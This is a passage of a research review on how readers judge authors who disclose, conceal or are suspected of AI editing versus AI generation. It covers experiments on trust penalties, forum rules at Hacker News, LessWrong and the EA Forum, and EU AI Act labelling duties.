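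The researchers named this loss the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Accounts of the study often cite a larger figure, the 16.6-point gap between profiles that participants judged "definitely human-written" and those they judged "definitely AI-generated". That gap is based on participants' own judgments, so it includes hosts they would have disliked anyway. The differences of 3 to 5 points are firmer evidence that expecting AI lowers trust in some authors, although they are averages across participants who did and did not suspect the AI-sounding profiles.

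In a live conversation, using AI and being suspected of using it can have opposite effects. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps suggest. They had 219 pairs of crowdworkers discuss how a platform should handle unfairly rejected work. They randomly chose who saw suggestions from Google's system, and participants didn't know whether their partner had them. On average, smart replies made up 14.3% of messages.

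Afterwards, participants rated their partner and estimated how often the partner had used smart replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative they found the partner and the less close they felt, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. Actual use, however, made partners seem more cooperative and likeable. The researchers could attribute this effect to the replies because they had assigned access to them at random.

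A second experiment suggests that the wording produced the gain. Smart replies tend to be cheerful, and when the researchers supplied negative ones instead, the conversations became more negative. The effect nearly disappeared when they excluded the smart replies from the analysis.

In this study, suspicion is only correlated with the loss, since a partner who argues or answers curtly may seem both uncooperative and machine-like. Suspicion was also a poor guide to who had used the tool. Its correlation with actual use was 0.22, so use accounts for only about 5% of the variation in what participants believed. Many people who typed every word themselves must have suffered some of the loss.

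More recent evidence confirms that suspicion lowers trust, but also shows that readers don't become suspicious unless something prompts them. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), other researchers have found the Replicant Effect in chats, online dating and email. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, telling readers that a message might come from a chatbot lowered their rating of the sender by about half a standard deviation, far less than knowing for certain did. Zhu and Molnar suggest that readers may have held back because falsely accusing someone seems worse than being fooled. If so, readers were more suspicious than their ratings showed.

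Joos and colleagues think the Replicant Effect probably did not appear because readers of the unlabelled LinkedIn posts had no such prompt. They did find a trace of the effect among participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI. These participants gave the edited posts lower trust ratings than the originals, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Because the study had not assigned them to be suspicious, they may simply have disliked the style.

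### When somebody else reveals it

In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared AI use that an organisation admits with AI use that comes out later, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They showed 1,500 American adults four real health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), laid out as social media posts. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made the messages without AI. Some participants saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had generated or edited each message, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw neither. Another group saw the messages with no mention of AI, then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

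Participants rated the agency's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. The group that learned of the AI afterwards rated it 0.50 points lower than the groups that saw a badge from the start, or about a third of a standard deviation. According to the researchers, the badge did not reduce trust in the agency. It lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points, and the words "edited" and "generated" had about the same effect.

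The paper also reports that people who saw the badge retained 17% less, but that figure is a drop in the odds of a correct answer. With an average score of 6.32 out of 8, the loss is about a quarter of a question.

Explicitly denying AI use produced no statistically significant increase in the messages' credibility compared with not mentioning AI. If readers had already been suspicious of unlabelled messages, a denial should have raised their credibility. This result fits the evidence from emails that readers assume a human author unless something makes them doubt it.

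The half-point loss is probably larger than the effect of exposure alone. Participants saw the late news in a separate message shortly before they rated the agency, while the badge was a small mark on a post, so part of the difference may come from how prominent and recent the information was. Participants also learned that the agency had chosen to keep quiet, so they were judging concealment as well as AI use. And people may hold a government health agency to stricter standards of openness than the owner of a heat pump.

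In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, and trust fell further when someone else exposed them. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke calls exposure by a third party, for example with a detector, "the worst possible outcome" for trust. Detectors can be wrong, as the tests on lightly edited texts show, so an author may lose trust without having done what the flag implies.

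An author who has used AI therefore faces a gamble. Let *D* be the trust lost by disclosing it, *E* the larger loss from exposure and *q* the share of readers who would find out. Silence costs less trust than disclosure only if

*q* × *E* < *D*, or *q* < *D* / *E*

In a made-up example where disclosure lowers trust by 0.2 points and exposure lowers it by 0.5, silence loses less trust on average as long as fewer than 40% of readers find out. In the health experiment, the loss from disclosure (*D*) was close to zero for trust in the agency, so by that measure disclosure was better even if exposure was unlikely. But disclosure reduced belief in the messages, which a health campaign depends on. The formula also leaves out whether the author owes readers the information.

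### Why trust falls

A common explanation for the loss of trust is missing effort. Zhu and Molnar use signalling theory, an idea from economics that a signal is more believable if it takes more effort or money to send. A handwritten apology is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more time and is harder to fake. A chatbot removes most of that effort. One of their participants, on learning that a chatbot had written Alex's message, called Alex "lazy and insincere". An Airbnb participant wondered what else a host who used AI would be lazy about. Furze recounts that the blog post that popularised "AI;DR" asked why anyone should read what its author couldn't be bothered to write.

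If missing effort lowered trust by itself, readers in the first Airbnb experiment should have trusted hosts less when AI had written all the profiles, but they did not. Effort could still explain the results if readers compare hosts. They would learn nothing about a particular host when a site writes everyone's profile, but when only some hosts use AI, those hosts would look lazy beside the others. Jakesch and colleagues prefer the explanation that readers ignore the source of a text unless sources differ. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

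Another explanation is that using AI makes the author seem insincere. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), people thought less of creative writing when they believed that a model had written it or helped with it, and differences in perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the drop. This is suggestive, but readers who dislike a text may rate it lower on everything, including authenticity. Zhu and Molnar had readers rate Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, skill and diligence, which they had planned from the start to average into one score. The ratings were very strongly correlated, which makes it very hard to tell whether readers objected to laziness or to insincerity.

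Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning that people regard AI use as improper for the task. Their experiments also show that a general dislike of algorithms doesn't fully explain the loss. In *The transparency dilemma*, the loss was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but it did not vanish. Zhu and Molnar likewise reported in The Conversation that frequent AI users were only slightly less harsh than other people in judging a sender who had used AI.

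Readers may also doubt whether the text expresses the author's own view, with some reason. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. Writers generally disliked seeming more extreme, yet they accepted texts that made them seem so. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

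Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the shift towards more extreme positions. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to select the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the shift by more than half, but it also reduced the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph from 59% to 49%.

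The accuracy finding shows that readers could reasonably have this doubt, but not that it causes their loss of trust. Furze compares AI use with ghostwriting, which audiences have long tolerated when the ideas and the responsibility belong to the named person. An experiment could test this by telling some readers that a colleague had polished the text and others that a chatbot had. Both groups should trust the author less if the loss comes from missing effort, but only the second should if it comes from something specific to AI.

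The effect of concealment is easier to isolate, because the health experiment kept the messages the same and changed when people learned of the AI. Even allowing for how prominent the news item was, the half-point gap suggests that hiding AI use adds to the harm of using it.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

The table compares what readers knew with how the text actually came about.

| What readers knew | Study | How the text came about | Effect on trust |
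|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Röttger and colleagues | A model wrote it from a person's notes | +1.56p out of 20p |
| Nothing about AI | Joos and colleagues | A model edited a person's post | None detectable |
| AI might have written it | Zhu and Molnar | A chatbot wrote it | −0.26, compared with −1.33 when they knew |
| AI wrote some of the texts | Jakesch and colleagues | People wrote it | −3 to −5 points out of 100 |
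| News reports revealed AI use | Long and colleagues | People wrote it | −0.50 out of 7, compared with an early label |

The second premise of the argument against AI editing is that readers trust an author less when they notice AI use or hear of it. The lower three rows support this, but in all three the readers had in mind a text that a model might have written in full. In the first Airbnb experiment, trust fell only where AI use set some authors apart from others, so the loss could shrink if nearly everyone used the same help.

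The fourth premise is that the loss outweighs what the author gains from better prose. In the formula introduced earlier, *p* × *L* (the share of readers who find out times the trust they lose) must be greater than the gain *G*. No study has measured all three for the same text, but two experiments allow a rough comparison. The gain for edited LinkedIn posts was 0.016 points on a scale that spans four, or 0.4% of its range. The loss in the health experiment was 0.50 points on a scale that spans six, or about 8%. With these values, the expected loss exceeds the gain if more than about one reader in 20 finds out. At the upper end of the LinkedIn study's confidence interval, the gain is about 3% of the range, and more than a third of readers would have to find out. These thresholds are only illustrative because the two experiments differ in many ways.

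The gain is larger when a model writes from notes, but the loss is probably larger too. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the gap between a known human writer and a known chatbot user was 1.69 standard deviations, about five times the loss in the health experiment. An author who has a chatbot write a thank-you note stands to lose much more if found out than an author whose agency posted about strep throat.

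Asking a model for edits that increase readers' trust in a post can also make the editing easier to notice. In the LinkedIn experiment, participants marked 49% of the posts with an added idea as AI, compared with 39% of the posts that a model had only refined. The added idea raised trust by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The extra suspicion would cancel that gain only if each additional suspicious reader's trust fell by more than two points, which is unlikely. By this measure, authors gain more trust by letting the model invent something than by asking only for a polish, although an invented claim gives readers better grounds for distrust than a reworded sentence does.

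The balance also depends on the writer. The heat-pump owner already sounds confident and has a specific experience to report, so AI editing may do little to improve how readers see her, and a few suspicious replies could outweigh that benefit. Someone who writes hesitantly or in a second language may gain much more, because AI raised apparent confidence most for the least confident writers and greatly increased the odds of passing for a native speaker. For that writer, the fourth premise may well be false even if a fair number of readers notice the editing.

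## Whether readers judge disclosed editing more mildly than disclosed generation

Readers usually think better of an author who had AI edit a text than of one who had AI write it. The difference depends on the kind of writing and on how the disclosure describes the model's role. Readers of a work email may lose almost no trust in an author who discloses AI editing, whereas readers of short stories seem to mark a text down about as much for AI help as for AI authorship. The third premise of the argument against AI editing is that readers lose trust over editing as well as generation, and only experiments that include both can test it.

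### One message, three accounts of its origin

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (April 2026), compared unaided, edited and generated writing directly. The Macquarie University researchers showed each of 642 people a short message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. After reading it, participants learned one of three things about its origin. JT had written it alone, JT had partly written it and used an AI tool to "refine and present their thoughts", or an AI tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. (Formosa and Bankins have received research funding from Facebook.)

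The main analysis covers the 547 participants who afterwards correctly identified who had written the message. They rated JT's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What readers learned | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT used AI to refine it | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Full AI authorship lowered JT's score by about 1.4 points in both settings. AI help lowered it by 0.79 points on social media but only 0.15 in the email, a drop that could easily be due to chance. With about 90 to 100 people in each group, however, the email data are also compatible with a drop of up to about 0.4 points. The researchers suggest that people expect personal expression on social media but see AI as a productivity tool at work. The two messages also differed in tone and layout, which may explain part of the difference between settings.

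A forum post about a heat pump is probably closer to the social media case. The loss there, 0.79 points, is 13% of the scale's range, while the gain from editing was at most about 3% of the range in the LinkedIn experiment with unlabelled posts. When every reader learns of the editing, the loss on social media is therefore likely to outweigh the gain from better prose.

Participants were about as willing to use JT's information in forming their own opinion when JT had written with AI help as when JT had written alone. They were clearly less willing only when AI had written the message alone.

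Participants who were told that AI was involved misidentified the author more often (18% in the group with AI help and 22% in the group with full AI authorship) than those told that JT wrote alone (4%). In the group with AI help, 92% of those who got it wrong answered that a human had written the message. Sahebi and colleagues see this as possible resistance to the idea of AI authorship. But "a human" is a defensible answer about a text that JT partly wrote and a model refined, so some of these participants may not count refined writing as AI's work. Including all participants in the analysis did not change the main results.

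An earlier experiment by Li, Liang and colleagues (not the team behind the RACE detector), *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), used real drafts. First, 407 people produced essays or short stories of 200 to 250 words. Some wrote alone. Others wrote their own draft and could send parts of it to ChatGPT, which the researchers had set up to edit but not to write new content. For the rest, ChatGPT wrote the first draft and the person directed the revisions. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

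Next, 786 other people each rated six of these texts on a scale of up to five stars. About half of the raters learned beforehand how the texts were produced. Because both groups rated texts from the same pool, the difference between their ratings measures how this information affected the perceived quality of the texts, not trust in the writers.

Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the first draft lowered ratings of both essays and stories. Disclosing that it had only edited the text lowered ratings of stories but had no detectable effect on ratings of essays. This is consistent with readers judging editing more mildly than generation in essays, but detecting one effect and not the other does not prove that the two differ.

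Story ratings show little sign that readers judge disclosed editing more mildly than disclosed generation. Among raters who were confident in their own writing, disclosure lowered ratings by 0.18 stars for edited stories and 0.26 for generated ones. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.01 to 0.35 and 0.08 to 0.44, mostly overlap.

Readers who knew a story had been edited with AI also disagreed more in their ratings of it than readers who did not know, and the same was true of generated essays. The ratings an author receives after disclosing AI help therefore depend more on who is reading.

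### From a tenth of the sentences to all of them

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the disclosed amount of AI involvement. They recruited 261 people in Japan, each of whom read four of 18 texts and rated the supposed author. The texts covered six kinds of writing, including persuasion, personal letters, encyclopedia entries and fiction. The researchers then told participants that a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, "was generated or edited by AI", highlighted the sentences in question and asked for the same ratings again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with light corrections by one of the researchers.

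The study yielded 990 pairs of ratings. Trust, perceived caring, competence and likability all fell as the percentage rose. Nakano and colleagues fitted a line to these changes and did not report an average for each level, but the line allows a rough estimate for the lightest one. Their figures make sense only if they measured AI involvement in standard deviations from its average of 50%. For a descriptive text, such as an encyclopedia entry, the line is then

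change in trust = −4.68 − 3.24 × (AI percentage − 50) / 31.6

The change is a total over six ratings, each on a scale from −3 to +3. At 10%, it is −0.6, or about a tenth of a point per rating. At 100%, it is −9.8, or about 1.6 points per rating. At 0%, the line predicts a gain of 0.4, which fits the comments of readers who thought better of an author after hearing that no AI was involved.

Personal writing, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, lost more points. For this writing, the fitted line predicts a loss of about 0.4 points per rating at 10% AI involvement and 2.0 at 100%. It also predicts some loss at 0%, which is implausible, so the estimates for the lightest level are rough. A straight line can also hide a sudden drop between no AI involvement and a little.

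Readers' comments at the 10% level show the same contrast between kinds of writing. One reader of an apology letter doubted its sincerity because the writer had used AI at all. A reader of instructions for industrial equipment assumed that the AI had filled in gaps in a person's text and did not change the rating. Of the 183 comments that described AI as an acceptable helper, 125 were about texts with less than 50% AI involvement, while 77 of the 103 complaints about missing effort were about texts with 50% or more.

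The experiment tested how much AI contributed, not whether it edited or generated the text. A reader who saw two highlighted sentences could imagine that a model had edited them or written them.

Experiments on workplace messages also compare light and heavy AI use. According to USC Marshall, Cardon's business school, Coman and Cardon (2025) showed 1,100 professionals emails from managers, with the parts that AI had written or edited highlighted. In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman says that managers risk their trustworthiness when they use AI at medium to high levels for routine messages. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that 83% of participants thought a supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped a lot.

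PsyPost also reports that 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was the author of a lightly assisted message, compared with 25% for a heavily assisted one. Yet they did not find the heavily assisted emails less effective, so heavier use hurt their view of the sender but not of the message. Cardon told the site that small edits to professional emails are generally considered appropriate. The authorship percentages compare light use with heavy use, so they don't show how readers judge light use compared with none. Sahebi and colleagues' email result is better evidence on that question and suggests that the penalty for light use is small.

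### Where help costs as much as generation

Readers judge disclosed editing more mildly than disclosed generation, with creative writing the main exception. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, disclosing AI use lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the samples, and in most of the experiments the researchers told some participants that the author was AI and others that it was a person.

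The researchers tried to shrink the penalty by changing a story's perspective or characters, giving the AI a name and a personality, and telling participants about its abilities. None of these worked reliably.

Readers did not reliably judge work more mildly when it was described as a collaboration. In one experiment, different groups were told that a story was written by a person, by a person "using an AI model", or by an AI model. The two descriptions that mentioned AI lowered the story's appeal by similar amounts.

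The researchers repeated this test with 1,572 participants and five stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022 and were presumably written without AI. The loss was 0.393 points for an AI author and 0.390 for a person using AI. "Using an AI model" could mean anything from a spelling check to a single prompt, so this result is not strong evidence that readers judge AI help as harshly as AI generation. The experiments tested collaboration in general, and none told readers that a model had only edited a person's draft.

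Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments have a similar limit, because they mainly compared disclosure with silence rather than different degrees of editing. According to the University of Arizona, they had more than 5,000 participants, and they covered many kinds of workers, including analysts, professors and artists. The summary of *The transparency dilemma* reports that disclosure reduced trust regardless of its wording, whether people already knew about the AI, or whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The experiments don't show how much of that loss a writer would avoid by using AI only for grammar.

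Some of the loss of trust may not be specific to AI. According to a review by Sahebi and colleagues, Formosa and others found in 2024 that readers were less inclined to see the named person as the author when AI had helped more, and that more help from a human had the same effect. This is close to comparing a colleague's polishing with a chatbot's, but the study measured authorship, not trust.

Readers can also think less of a writer without thinking less of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rae in which a label for AI use made writers seem less qualified and less hard-working but did not change readers' trust in the quality of the writing.

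### What readers take the words to mean

How readers react to a disclosure depends on how they think the text was made. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when a label called them AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by people. Sahebi and colleagues explain that this happened because readers assumed AI had produced the headlines without any human oversight. A writer who labels a post "AI-generated" when AI only polished it may therefore lose trust because readers wrongly assume the same about the post.

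Other experiments on news have also mostly tested labels for full automation. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) criticizes this and compares low with high AI involvement, and one-line with detailed disclosures. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) likewise note that earlier research reveals little about how disclosures of different AI tasks compare. Their experiment with 683 people compared such disclosures.

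Jia and Liu (2021), cited by Sahebi and colleagues, found in an experiment that readers trusted news stories credited to human authors more than stories credited to AI or to a human and an AI together. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and a joint byline suggests that the AI helped write the story rather than proofread it.

The table shows how much of the generation penalty remained when readers were told that AI was less involved. The rows use different scales, so only the last column can be compared across them. The figures from Nakano and colleagues come from the fitted line, and those from Li and colleagues cover only raters who were confident in their own writing.

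| Study and text | What readers heard about the lighter case | Loss, lighter case | Loss, AI as author | Lighter as share of full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues, descriptive text | AI generated or edited 10% | 0.10 | 1.63 | 6% |
| Sahebi and colleagues, work email | AI helped to refine it | 0.15 | 1.42 | 11% |
| Nakano and colleagues, personal message | AI generated or edited 10% | 0.43 | 1.97 | 22% |
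| Sahebi and colleagues, social media post | AI helped to refine it | 0.79 | 1.44 | 55% |
| Li and colleagues, story | ChatGPT edited it | 0.18 | 0.26 | 69% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, story | A person wrote it using AI | 0.39 | 0.39 | 99% |

The kind of writing affects readers' reactions even when the description of AI use stays the same. Sahebi and colleagues used identical words for the email and the social media post, yet the share was 11% for the email and 55% for the post. Li and colleagues gave raters the same account of ChatGPT's editing for essays and stories, and only the stories' ratings fell. Readers seem to give less credit for limited AI use as a text comes closer to personal expression.

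Wording probably matters too, but these experiments give less direct evidence of it. The vaguest description in the table, that a person wrote the story using AI, also produced the largest share. But that row is about fiction, which readers judge strictly anyway, so the effect of wording is hard to separate from the effect of genre. Nakano and colleagues recommend disclosing what the AI did, such as correcting grammar, instead of how much of the text it affected. That is a sensible inference from their readers' comments, but they did not test it.

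### Which readers, and which authors

Readers who know AI well are generally more forgiving. In the Japanese experiment, trust fell about a fifth less steeply for readers one standard deviation above average on a measure of AI literacy. Readers rated their own skills for this measure, such as using AI for everyday tasks or telling whether they are dealing with a machine. The kind of writing had a larger effect than literacy, and even readers who knew AI well often expected people to write personal messages themselves.

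Li and colleagues found that the effect of disclosure depended on how well raters knew ChatGPT. When ChatGPT had written the first draft, disclosure lowered ratings mainly among people who did not know it well, by 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. When it had only edited a story, disclosure lowered ratings mainly among people who knew it well, by 0.26 stars. Perhaps people with more experience know how much a model can change when asked to edit, but the study did not test this. Raters who thought highly of their own writing were also more likely to mark down disclosed AI help.

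There is less evidence on whether readers treat some authors more harshly than others. A 2025 experiment varied the author's apparent race and gender along with the disclosure. Its 1,970 human raters gave lower ratings to articles with disclosed AI help, and the size of the drop did not depend on the author's apparent race or gender. Language models rating the same articles favoured those by women and Black authors when AI use was not disclosed, but not when it was. This difference could matter if an employer or a platform uses software to rate people's writing.

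Non-native speakers may have the most at stake, because they often use AI to get the language right rather than to avoid thinking. Sahebi and colleagues warn that a general penalty would be especially unfair to them. Nakano and colleagues expect readers to be more sympathetic if an author explains that AI helped with a language barrier. Neither team tested how readers respond to such an explanation.

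### Who thinks disclosure is necessary

Readers expect disclosure more than writers do. In August 2025, Fang, Wen and Lee gave 727 American adults a short description of a writing situation (*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, 2026). Half of the versions cast the participant as the reader and half as the writer. Each participant then said yes or no when asked whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI.

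The descriptions also varied four features of the AI use: whether the writer could have produced a similar text alone, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the model, and how directly the AI's text went into the final version. They also varied the purpose of the text, such as a job application, a tutorial or a story, but this made no clear difference.

The headline result is that the odds of calling disclosure necessary were 80% lower for writers than for readers. This figure applies to the case in which the model took the lead and the writer gave it little guidance. Fang and colleagues' statistical model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so we can work out the gap for a writer who steered the model deliberately:

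−1.593 (writer's perspective) + 1.547 (writer's perspective with deliberate steering) = −0.046

That corresponds to odds only about 5% lower, which is almost no gap. Deliberate steering made readers less likely to demand disclosure and, if anything, made writers slightly more likely to consider it necessary. Readers and writers therefore disagree mostly about texts that the writer did not deliberately steer.

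The same model can roughly compare how readers would see the polished heat-pump post and a generated one. The owner could have written a similar post herself and had a clear aim, whereas whoever posts a generated one might meet neither condition. If both paste the model's text unchanged and the effects simply add up, a reader's odds of demanding disclosure for the polished post would be about a seventh of those for the generated one. If 80% of readers demanded disclosure for the generated post, about 35% would for the polished one. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows that readers' views on disclosure depend more on the difference between editing and generation than their views on stories do.

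Effort had no detectable influence on the answers, though a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. This fits poorly with the idea that readers object to AI writing because it lacks effort, but a question about the duty to disclose is different from a question about trust.

Readers in other surveys also wanted to know when AI was used. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 6,000 news readers in which 94% hoped journalists would disclose their use of AI. They also cite an experiment in which writers were less likely to credit AI than a human helper. In the Macquarie study, participants rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7.

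Sahebi and colleagues asked the same participants how a disclosure of AI help would affect their view of a text. The average answer was 4.17, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The researchers call the mismatch between this answer and the measured penalties a disclosure paradox. But the question was about someone who used AI for help, and for the work email the prediction was nearly right, because JT's penalty for disclosed help was very small. It was clearly wrong only for the social media post.

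These attitudes may not last. Some Macquarie participants thought disclosure would become pointless once everyone used AI. The University of Arizona also lists as an open question whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

### Being told and having to guess

Disclosure experiments show how readers react when they know, or think they know, how a text was written. They do not show how many readers would have suspected AI without being told. They also do not show what readers conclude from the style alone, because the researchers tell them that AI was used and how much.

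In some experiments, researchers mislead readers about who wrote a text, which makes the results more informative about mistaken beliefs. Prizewinning human-written stories lost as much appeal when readers believed AI had written them as ChatGPT's stories did in similar tests. A writer who doesn't use AI can therefore suffer the same loss if readers become convinced that AI was involved.

Most of these experiments also don't test how readers react when writers disclose their own AI use. In the studies by Sahebi, Li and Nakano and their colleagues, the researchers told participants about the AI, so readers couldn't credit the writer for honesty or wonder why the writer was mentioning it. Schilke and Reimann's experiments, in which people disclosed their own use, are the exception.

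A suspicious reader has to guess how much AI did, and Altay and Gilardi's result suggests that many will guess too high. Suppose an author has a model polish a social media post. By the Macquarie figures, disclosing this lowers trust in the author by 0.79 points among readers who notice the disclosure. If the author doesn't disclose it, trust falls by 1.44 points among readers who become convinced that AI wrote the whole post, and doesn't change among the rest. On average, then, disclosure lowers trust more than silence unless over 55% of readers become convinced. For a work email, where disclosing AI help lowered trust by only 0.15 points, the threshold is about 11%.

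These limits are too low if readers only suspect AI use. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, the possibility that a chatbot was used hurt the sender about a fifth as much as certainty did. If the same ratio held here, even universal suspicion would hurt the social media post's author less than disclosure. For the work email, disclosure would be better only if more than about half the readers became suspicious. This calculation leaves out the greater harm to a writer whose AI use is exposed.

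## How forums, publishers and laws draw the line

Many sites and publishers have rules about AI editing, so writers can't always choose whether to disclose it. The rules differ most on light edits. Using a model to fix a few commas in a comment breaks the written rule on Hacker News, needs no disclosure on LessWrong, and is close to a use that the EA Forum recommends.

### Three forums

Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has the strictest wording: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." In March 2026, a thread about the rule by the user usefulposter, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

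The Hacker News moderator, who posts as dang, wrote in 2025 that the site had never allowed generated comments. He was reluctant to add a formal guideline, partly because the existing ones arguably implied the ban and partly because the area was still fuzzy.

When users asked why the new rule also covered editing, dang said it was meant to protect people who worried about their English from being attacked for trying to improve it. He had seen this happen to many users who ran a comment through ChatGPT to fix their grammar. He added that all the site's rules have grey areas and that moderators apply this one with care.

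His reason applies best to edits that readers notice. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that good uses of AI are meant to go unnoticed, so the comments that look AI-written may be a small share of those written with its help. A moderator who sees only the attacks will overestimate the risk of a light correction. The commenter also wanted a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop", which would protect the same vulnerable users by restricting what their accusers can say.

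LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, changed its policy on AI use in March 2026. The old guideline asked authors who used AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words and to avoid typical AI-assistant style. In practice the guideline was a ban, and moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

Under the new policy, text that a model wrote or "substantially" edited must go into a marked block that names the model. The policy exempts code, text that a model lightly edited, and text in the author's own words that uses facts or arguments found with a model's help. It defines "substantially" only in a footnote, "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, the site's administrator Oliver Habryka said that line edits and changes to a few scattered sentences are fine, but rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is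 not.

LessWrong's moderators base the rule on testimony, the idea that readers of a post want to learn what its author believes and how firmly. If someone asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the author should not have to answer that the sentence came from a model. The moderators also say that AI editing often changes the meaning by adding qualifiers and swapping words, and that authors tend to miss these changes.

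The site also uses software that automatically rejects posts above a certain detection score, and the moderators announced that they would lower this threshold. The written rule concerns how much the model changed, which the author knows, but the software estimates this from the finished text, and its estimate may differ.

The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, at first asked authors to disclose AI writing. The policy failed in two ways. Some people added disclosures although they had used no AI, or had used it only for research. Others opened low-effort generated posts by claiming they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Because disclosure can make readers trust an author less, such a rule tends to burden careful authors more than careless ones.

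Since 3 July 2026, the forum has automatically scanned posts with Pangram and labelled them. A post can be labelled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or get no label. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries to leave some posts with a little AI writing unlabelled. Authors can see the label by saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators.

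The moderators describe this as a "liberal" middle way between banning AI text and leaving everything to readers' votes. They call Pangram's results "remarkably accurate" but give no figures, and they could check them only on posts whose history they knew. Readers could also take the label "Mostly AI-written" to mean that a model supplied most of the ideas in a post it had only reworded.

### What EU law requires

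Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets separate transparency rules for the makers of AI systems and the people who publish with them. Makers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, as the European Commission explains. As adopted in 2024, the article exempts systems from this duty when they only assist with standard editing, which the Act does not define, or when they don't substantially change the user's input or its meaning.

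Without the exemption, makers would have to mark even a text in which a chatbot had fixed one comma. Companies are now working out how to apply such marks. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out its plans for marking Claude's text.

Since 2 August 2026, publishers have had to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*, the duty applies to content that has had no human review or editorial control. Grosereanu (2026), in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI*, reported that the Commission's guidelines do not require companies to label every text made with AI.

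The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. It sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally judged it an adequate way to show compliance.

Under European law, a news site can publish a fully generated article without a label if an editor checks it and someone takes responsibility for it. Under LessWrong's policy, however, a generated text counts as "LLM output" even after a person has revised it.

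### Four hard cases

The table shows how each rule applies to four kinds of AI help. The text is assumed to be a comment on Hacker News and a post on the other two forums, and the author is assumed to be a private person. The EA Forum entries are partly guesses, because the label depends on the score.

| Case | Hacker News | LessWrong | EA Forum | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-native speaker has a model correct the grammar | Against the wording; moderators use judgement | Allowed, no block | Allowed, probably no label | No label |
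| A model cleans up a dictated text | Against the wording; no stated exception | Allowed, no block if the clean-up is light | Allowed, label depends on score | No label |
| A model rewrites a paragraph for clarity | Banned | Block needed | Allowed, label depends on score | No label |
| An author and a model draft the text back and forth | Banned | Block needed | Allowed, probably labelled | No label |

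The last column is the same in every row because the publishing duty does not cover personal, non-professional use. A heating company that published the same texts as public information could also avoid the label by reviewing them and taking editorial responsibility.

The EA Forum's advice says a non-native speaker can ask a model to point out grammar mistakes and then correct them. The forum also accepted a full redraft by the model, with a note at the top. This advice dates from when the forum had a disclosure rule, and a moderator has since said that authors no longer need to disclose by hand.

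LessWrong's policy did not mention dictation at first. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, described dictating a rough draft, giving the recording to Gemini with samples of his writing, and editing the result. He thought the new rule would force him to put several popular posts into AI blocks. Habryka replied that he had not had transcription in mind when considering the policy, and that light editing afterwards needed no block. Another moderator noted that the posts Nanda had linked all scored 0.0 on the site's detector.

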